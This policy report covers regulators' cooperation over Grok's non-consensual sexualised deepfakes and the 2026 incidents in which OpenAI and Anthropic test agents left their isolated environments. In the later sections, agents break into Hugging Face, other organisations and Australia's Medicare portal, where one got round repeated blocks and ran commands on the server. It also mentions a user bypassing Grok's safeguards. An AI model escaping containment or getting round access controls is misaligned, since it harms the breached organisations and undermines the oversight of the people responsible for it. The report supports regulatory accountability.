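The Global Privacy Assembly's working group on enforcement cooperation, co-chaired by the authorities of Guernsey, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong and Norway, coordinated a joint statement signed by 61 authorities. The signatories include five authorities from Canada and three from Mexico, so they represent fewer than 61 countries. JOIC's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) contains the full text, dated 23 February. The Canadian, British and Irish signatories had already opened their own cases by then.

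The signatories set out four expectations for any organisation that develops or uses such image generators:

- safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against intimate images made without consent;
- openness about what the system can do and what happens to people who misuse it;
- an accessible way for people to have harmful images of themselves removed quickly;
- extra protection for children.

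The signatories did not name Grok, xAI or X. They committed to "aim to share information on their approaches" to the problem, where their laws allow. This covers strategies and policies but not necessarily case documents. No signatory had to open an investigation, wait for another authority or accept its findings. A company that ignored the statement faced only the national laws that already applied to it.

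The statement did show that dozens of privacy authorities consider such images their responsibility, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss one regulator's theory as eccentric. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a more cautious case for it in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026). She pointed out that EU law requires its regulators to cooperate, whereas nothing binds the signatories, but she thought voluntary cooperation had worked before, even when it ended in separate cases. She was more worried about the United States, where xAI is based. It has no federal data protection regulator, and no American authority signed the statement.

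### What the regulators shared

Canada's commissioner co-chairs the working group, but his June 2026 report does not mention any documents, tests or findings from a foreign regulator. He described his main sources as written submissions from the companies and publicly available material. Foreign regulators may still have helped, because they can pass on leads that never appear in a report. The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that "the vast majority of compliance activities can be discussed to some level".

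The British documents show much the same thing. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), describes an extensive body of information that the regulator gathered with its own formal powers. Ofcom belongs to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which has no enforcement powers. A spokesperson told Jahangir that national rules and limits on information sharing shape what members can do together. The Australian regulator also reported close contact with its counterparts. Neither regulator would give details.

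The ICO (2026) wrote that it was working with Ofcom and international regulators "to ensure our roles are aligned". Outsiders can check only the domestic part of this claim. On 3 February, the ICO announced its investigation and Ofcom published an update on its own investigation. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called this coordinated. Ofcom had already been investigating for three weeks, so the two regulators probably coordinated their announcements and division of work more than the start of their investigations.

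None of these regulators described an agreement on who would go first or what to demand, except in the EU, where the Data Protection Commission (2026) is acting as X's lead authority. Even there, the European Commission is running its own case under a different law.

As a result, several regulators are investigating the same issue. Ofcom and the European Commission are examining whether X properly assessed the risks before it launched the features, and the Irish regulator whether X carried out the assessment that the GDPR requires. The Canadian commissioner had already obtained the companies' privacy assessments. X did not update its assessment to cover the newer image model until March 2026, after the scandal, and xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The commissioner published this in June, where every other regulator could read it. Publication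 did not require a regulatory network, and it may have been the most useful information sharing in the affair.

### France's requests to the United States

The French criminal case did involve operational help from abroad. The Paris prosecutor's office opened the case in January 2025 after two complaints about X, and widened it after further reports that Grok had spread sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France (Paris prosecutor's office, 2026). On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched X's offices in France with Europol, the EU police agency, present. Europol had sent a specialist analyst, according to Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026).

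The search could reach only what X kept in France. France sought evidence and witnesses in the United States through mutual legal assistance, but in mid-April the US Justice Department refused several requests. These included efforts to compel interviews with Musk and others at X, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). In a letter that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, US officials called the case "politically charged". According to Reuters, they argued that France was using criminal law to regulate a forum for free expression in a way contrary to the US First Amendment.

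The French case included both suspected offences that are also crimes in the US, such as complicity in distributing child abuse images, and Holocaust denial, which US law protects as speech. A request limited to the shared offences might have been harder to refuse, but it might also have failed, because the US officials objected to the whole prosecution.

Information also went from France to the United States. Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* that the prosecutors had in March alerted the US Justice Department and Securities and Exchange Commission to a suspicion, still unproven, that someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing.

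Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place both, along with three companies, under formal investigation. If they ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

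### What the companies conceded

The companies' main argument was that users were responsible. X argued this in its first public reply in Britain, and xAI later sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported. In Canada, both companies argued that the person who typed the prompt, not the company, was using the personal information. The commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool as a business.

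The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to yearly outside audits, quarterly reports with evidence, and regular checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards. X claimed that its early measures had roughly halved the violations, but did not give the original number. The commissioner, who can only make recommendations, therefore left the complaint unresolved.

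In France, X called the search "law enforcement theater" and denied any wrongdoing, according to LexisNexis. In Britain, Ofcom reported in October that the companies had barred users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic content with the separate app's image generator, even though Ofcom doubted that the Act fully covered that app. X also closed gaps in its age checks. Ofcom then set aside the part of its case about protecting children from pornography, without making findings on it, and kept the part about illegal content.

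Reuters journalists found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that the European Commission has fined only two companies under the Digital Services Act, X in December 2025 and the shopping site Temu in May 2026. X's fine came before the Grok case.

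### Added pressure or duplicated work

The case for parallel action rests mainly on the events of January. X launched the editing button even though the EU had just fined it €120 million over other matters. Within three weeks, several governments had demanded answers or blocked the service, and xAI had restricted all three versions of Grok for users everywhere. Riedenstein, a technology policy analyst, noted that the British government and the European Commission each took credit, and argued that the episode showed what governments might achieve together. Parallel cases are also harder to stop through political pressure. The US State Department threatened Britain over its investigation, Lawfare reported, but pressure on Britain could not end the cases in Canada or Ireland.

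xAI introduced its first restrictions on 8 January, before Ofcom, Canada or the EU had opened a formal case over the images, so the timing does not show how much the regulators contributed. Bad publicity, informal inquiries and the fear of more blocking may have been enough to prompt those restrictions.

There is less evidence that the company settled with the weakest regulator, because its promises to Canada did not close the British, Irish or EU cases. The more serious problem is duplication, since each regulator has had to gather its own evidence on the same safeguards. The concessions also vary by country. Canada obtained audits, for example, and Britain obtained a block on pornography that applies only there. A shared technical test of Grok, repeated after each change, would have answered the question the Canadian commissioner had to leave open.

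American authorities are better placed to get the companies' internal records. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI subsidiary, under consumer protection law (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, and that limiting the tool to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026). xAI replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. If the lawsuits go ahead, the states can ask American courts to order the companies to hand over documents, and any that become public would be available to foreign regulators too.

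## The European AI Office and the agent breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) The two American companies held nearly all the evidence, whereas anyone could look at the images Grok produced. On 2 August the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand answers from both companies. By early December it had questioned each of them twice but had not opened formal proceedings.

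### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI traced the activity to its own models, and it said so publicly the next day. The models had left an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A month later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model, which it had never meant to sell.

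OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three unnamed organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and in the worst case one of them reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the incidents would probably have gone uninvestigated without Anthropic's review.

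### The AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude for the whole EU, while national authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). There is therefore no lead authority, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary does not affect who handles the case.

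Most duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It now has four main powers, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describe:

1. **Requests for information** (Article 91). The AI Office can ask for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of possible fines.
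2. **Access to models** (Article 92). If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.
3. **Measures** (Article 93). The Commission can require a company to correct a failure or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. **Fines** (Article 101). The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties, but also for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

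Before August, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI had given it access to a new model, but Anthropic had not yet done so for Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency instead. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson promised to use the new powers to obtain access if necessary.

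The AI Office still cannot send inspectors to San Francisco. Its power to inspect premises and interview staff covers certain AI products, such as a chatbot a company builds on its own model, but not the models themselves. It can, however, fine a company that sells in Europe for not answering its requests for information.

The AI Office also has to choose its cases. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Ireland's privacy regulator has about twice as many people in total. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

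### What a 3 percent fine would amount to

The cap is $30 million for every $1 billion of revenue. The Act bases it on revenue in the financial year before the decision, so the cap on a fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which neither company has published in full.

OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, which would give a cap of about $390 million. Its 2026 revenue is almost certainly higher. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. The growth rates in that report imply about $33 billion for the first nine months, so Anthropic's cap for a 2027 decision would be about $1 billion even without the fourth quarter.

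These are upper limits, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. An order to withdraw a leading model from the EU could cost either company more, since it would lose EU sales of that model while the order stood.

### Which incidents the companies must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

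The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The deadlines are in the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A signatory must send its first report within:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
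- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day limit fits both cases best. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July and Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so their deadlines would be 25 July and 29 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies were probably on time if a private briefing counts, but the Commission has not published the dates of the formal reports.

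The deadline is weak because it runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's earliest incident was about three months old by then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, acknowledged the problem in Lisbon on 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

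| Incident | When | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, according to Virkkunen |
| German wiki for developers (OpenAI) | May to July 2026 | Four independent researchers | Accounts differ |
| RubyGems, a software registry (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Independent researchers | None by 18 September |

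In the German case, the researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, which had used the wiki as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to be a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's quoted words do not specify the incident, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. He declined to say when the report arrived.

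A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly, and the law leaves room for that reading. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property, or the environment. It does not specifically mention break-ins. The code's five-day category does, but a company still has to decide which breaches are serious.

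Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. Those reports go to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025), but the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the draft guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident, and called for a way for outsiders to report. The Hugging Face breach six months later, which ECO says involved more than 700 agents, supports their criticism. The German wiki and RubyGems cases support their call for outside reporting, since outsiders found both. The AI Office has since opened tools for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies, although the complaint tool covers alleged violations by companies, not incidents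 in general.

### From voluntary documents to formal questions

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had already received them. Many of these requests concerned copyright and training data. A second set, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models.

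OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the breaches. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Virkkunen named both companies as recipients on 9 October. That day the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), one question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

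In a second round of questions, the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates these questions to October. Virkkunen, the more direct source, told reporters in Lisbon that the questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture.

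Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. When several outlets wrote in October that the EU was already "investigating" the companies, they were describing the requests for information.

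So far the cooperation has consisted of two companies answering one regulator. The public does not know what they sent or whether any of the breached organisations was in the EU.

### Does the research exemption cover the breaches?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running internal tests, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never for sale.

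In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the exemption covers tests before release and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. On his reading, the EU would learn of the next such breach only if the company chose to disclose it.

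A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took the opposite view. The official said the AI Office will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act partly supports this view, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that a company sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody set up these breaches, so a company could reasonably argue that an accident does not turn an internal test into a real-world one.

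The Commission has two better arguments. One is that some of the models were already on the market. Küsters describes the model as unreleased, but OpenAI's account includes GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private data held on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) likewise conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The argument is harder to apply to Anthropic, which has not said whether each of its tests came before or after the model's release.

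The other argument rests on a different duty in Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this argument, the Commission would not need to show that an escape cancels the exemption. The companies could still reply that Article 55 protects the public from models on the market, and that an internal prototype is not on the market. A court would have to decide how a duty that mentions development fits with an exemption for development.

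Timing is another difficulty, because both sets of breaches happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August. Any fine may therefore have to be for failures that continued after that date, or for misleading answers to the AI Office's questions. A fine for misleading answers would avoid most of the dispute over the exemption, which may be one reason the Office is asking so many questions first.

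### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC, which regulates both companies in the United States, is examining the events of the same summer under consumer law. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press (2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, reported that the inquiry had been going on for months. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

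The FTC therefore has stronger powers to obtain evidence. It can summon employees and ask a US court to enforce its demands, which the AI Office cannot do. But the AI Office enforces a more specific law, the AI Act, which directly requires companies to assess risks and report incidents, and allows fines if they don't. The FTC must show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive, for example because it misled customers about its safeguards, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that general ban.

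The FTC and the AI Office can in principle exchange files, though the conditions depend on which one is sharing. The SAFE WEB Act also covers agencies of multinational organisations such as the EU, so the FTC could share its files with the AI Office if the Office promised to keep them confidential. The FTC could help more easily with a suspicion that a company had deceived its customers about safety than with a missing incident report.

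In the other direction, Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees its protection. The Commission has no publicly known arrangement of this kind with the FTC for AI Act cases. The companies could sign waivers, but each regulator could then check the answers the other had received.

Neither body has announced any exchange about the breaches. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating, but ECO's account does not mention any contact with them or with the FTC. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said it is working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on unintended AI behaviour. The company is therefore probably the main link between these agencies, since only it knows what it has told each one.

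The AI Office can also check OpenAI's replies against two public reports without asking the FTC for anything. OpenAI released a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

### American hostility to EU enforcement

The Trump administration objects to EU technology enforcement in general. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reported. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

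The clearest effect is probably on cooperation. The Justice Department's refusal to help France over X and the FTC chairman's letters about European online safety laws suggest that Brussels could not count on American help here either, although they did not concern the AI Act.

An effect on the Commission's own decisions is harder to detect. Before August, a group of researchers and civil society organisations urged it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", which suggests they feared it might not. The Commission has moved step by step since then, but Virkkunen described requests for information as the normal first stage, and no source attributes the possible delay until January to American pressure. The Google fine suggests the Commission will act against a large American company despite the risk of retaliation.

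The FTC's inquiry also makes it harder to portray this case as an attack on American firms, because an American agency is asking the same companies about the same kind of incident. But Washington could cite the inquiry to argue that the Commission should leave the matter to the companies' home regulator.

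## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. No Australian law required AI companies to report such incidents. The government learned of the break-in almost twelve weeks later, from an email to a public mailbox.

### What the agent did

Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, runs the portal and publishes Medicare statistics there. OpenAI was testing an internal model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at a press conference in New York that the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference* transcript, 2026). It reached both public and non-public files.

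OpenAI's email to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), said the model had found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to the email, the model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and the government has reported none either.

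Accounts of what agents did on other Australian websites differ. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had approached three more sites but behaved there as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Information Age reported that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. Marles may have counted only what the agent obtained. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

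### From the breach to the announcement

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Together with ministers' statements, they show when each part of the government learned of the incident. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
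|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the flaw is real, and their chief alerts other technology executives | 87 |
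| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | 88 |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells Gallagher | 91 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
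| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Albanese's statement and the timeline in the tabled documents both put it in June, though one report gives 18 July. The widely quoted gap of 84 days runs from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

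For the first 54 of those days, nobody appears to have noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date of discovery, which fits the tabled documents. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 29 days later. During those 29 days, Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in California, and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about it by then.

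The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for reports of security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reported Gallagher's acknowledgement that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia waited twelve days before contacting the company. This was probably partly because OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw existed, when the more urgent problem was that an AI agent had already used it.

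The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would go public about the breach before the government was ready. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six cases that did not include the Australian breach.

### What Australia could compel

Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* pointed out that it was up to the company whether to disclose such an incident. Australia's existing reporting duties fall on the organisation that suffers a breach. Privacy law requires whoever holds personal data to report a serious leak, and critical infrastructure law requires operators to report cyberattacks on their own systems. Neither duty applies to a company whose software carried out the breach.

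Criminal law covers foreign intruders, but the main offence of accessing restricted data requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not know what the agent was doing until August. Marles said the taskforce would examine what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether this was why OpenAI had not been charged, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

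The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have made that report. Without a criminal investigation, the police had no basis for a search warrant or a request to the United States for mutual legal assistance. Since 2024, an agreement between the two countries has also let Australian agencies order some electronic data directly from American providers, but it covers only serious crimes and was written with customers' accounts in mind, so it would be poorly suited to obtaining a company's own test logs.

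The other bodies had less power over OpenAI:

- **The Australian Signals Directorate**, the electronic intelligence agency that also runs the national cyber security centre, helped with the forensic investigation of government systems. It could not order an American company to hand over records.
- **The taskforce**, led by the prime minister's department, reviewed the government's own procedures and considered changes to the law. Its officials could put questions to OpenAI but could not require answers.
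- **Parliament's joint committee on AI** can summon people in Australia but cannot enforce a summons in California. Altman declined to appear on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported. Stan (2026), in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, had reported that a Senate inquiry wanted to hear from both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

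Services Australia's server could show which files someone had read or written. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence, including the agent's instructions, the steps it took and the other sites it visited. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI's search for similar incidents was also voluntary. The company said its own models were helping it review around 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon said it had found no further incidents on Australian websites. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. Australian agencies can check their own server logs for traces, but they cannot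 repeat either company's search.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to cooperate. Both companies have told parliament that changes to Australian copyright law are needed to encourage data centres and model training there, and the government wants the investment. This gave Australia some leverage, much as the European market did for Italy.

### Whether American authorities knew

No public evidence shows that an American agency knew of the Australian breach before the Australian government did. Albanese said there had been no notification "at all" until 10 September, which implies that the US government had not warned Australia either. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, so an American agency could have known at most about four weeks before the Australian government, unless it found the activity by other means.

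The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI had reportedly begun by then, but there is no evidence that the company had told the FTC about the Australian incident. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

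If an American agency had known about the breach, it could have told Australia. ASD belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose members routinely exchange warnings about cyber threats. The SAFE WEB Act also lets the FTC share files with Australian regulators, but only on written request, and Australia could not have made one because it had not noticed the breach.

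### What would have shortened the delay

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting the people affected, and had learned to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. It has also added monitoring so that staff can stop a training run if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

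The explanation is plausible for the first few days after discovery. It is less convincing for 29 days, because the email only briefly described the access and offered to explain more.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but did not publish the review. It plans a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists other duties under consideration, such as maintaining safety controls throughout development and publishing safety frameworks. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that neglect reasonable precautions and whose models then cause harm.

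None of this is law yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the central recommendation, which asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. Before the breach became public, Albanese and the state premiers had agreed to pass national AI laws early in 2027, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* in Sydney.

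The table estimates what each change would have done to the 83 days between the breach and the email.

| Change | Probable effect in this case |
|---|---|
| OpenAI notifies as soon as it finds a breach | Saves up to 29 days |
| The law sets a five-day deadline from discovery, as the EU's code does for serious cybersecurity breaches | Saves about 24 days |
| OpenAI monitors its agents' internet use as they work | Saves almost all 83 days, if staff notice the breach |
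| Independent experts work inside AI companies, as the parliamentary committee recommended | Saves up to 29 days, or more if they see test runs as they happen |
| Parliament creates a "failure to prevent" offence | Saves no time directly, but gives companies a reason to monitor |
| Government agencies escalate reports faster | Saves nothing before the email, but several of the 14 days after it |

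Monitoring would save the most time, but Xinhua's account mentions it only for training runs. The Medicare breach happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI would have to monitor evaluations too. Its framework of 16 September would probably have helped little. Tom's Hardware reported that cases affecting another organisation go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". That commitment covers publication and sets no deadline for telling the victim.

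An Australian reporting deadline that ran from discovery, like the EU's, would not address the 54 days in which nobody knew about the incident. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Parliament could reduce this risk by also requiring companies to review their test runs regularly. HeadTopics reported that companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. That protection would need to cover the proposed offence, or a prompt report could become evidence against the company that made it.

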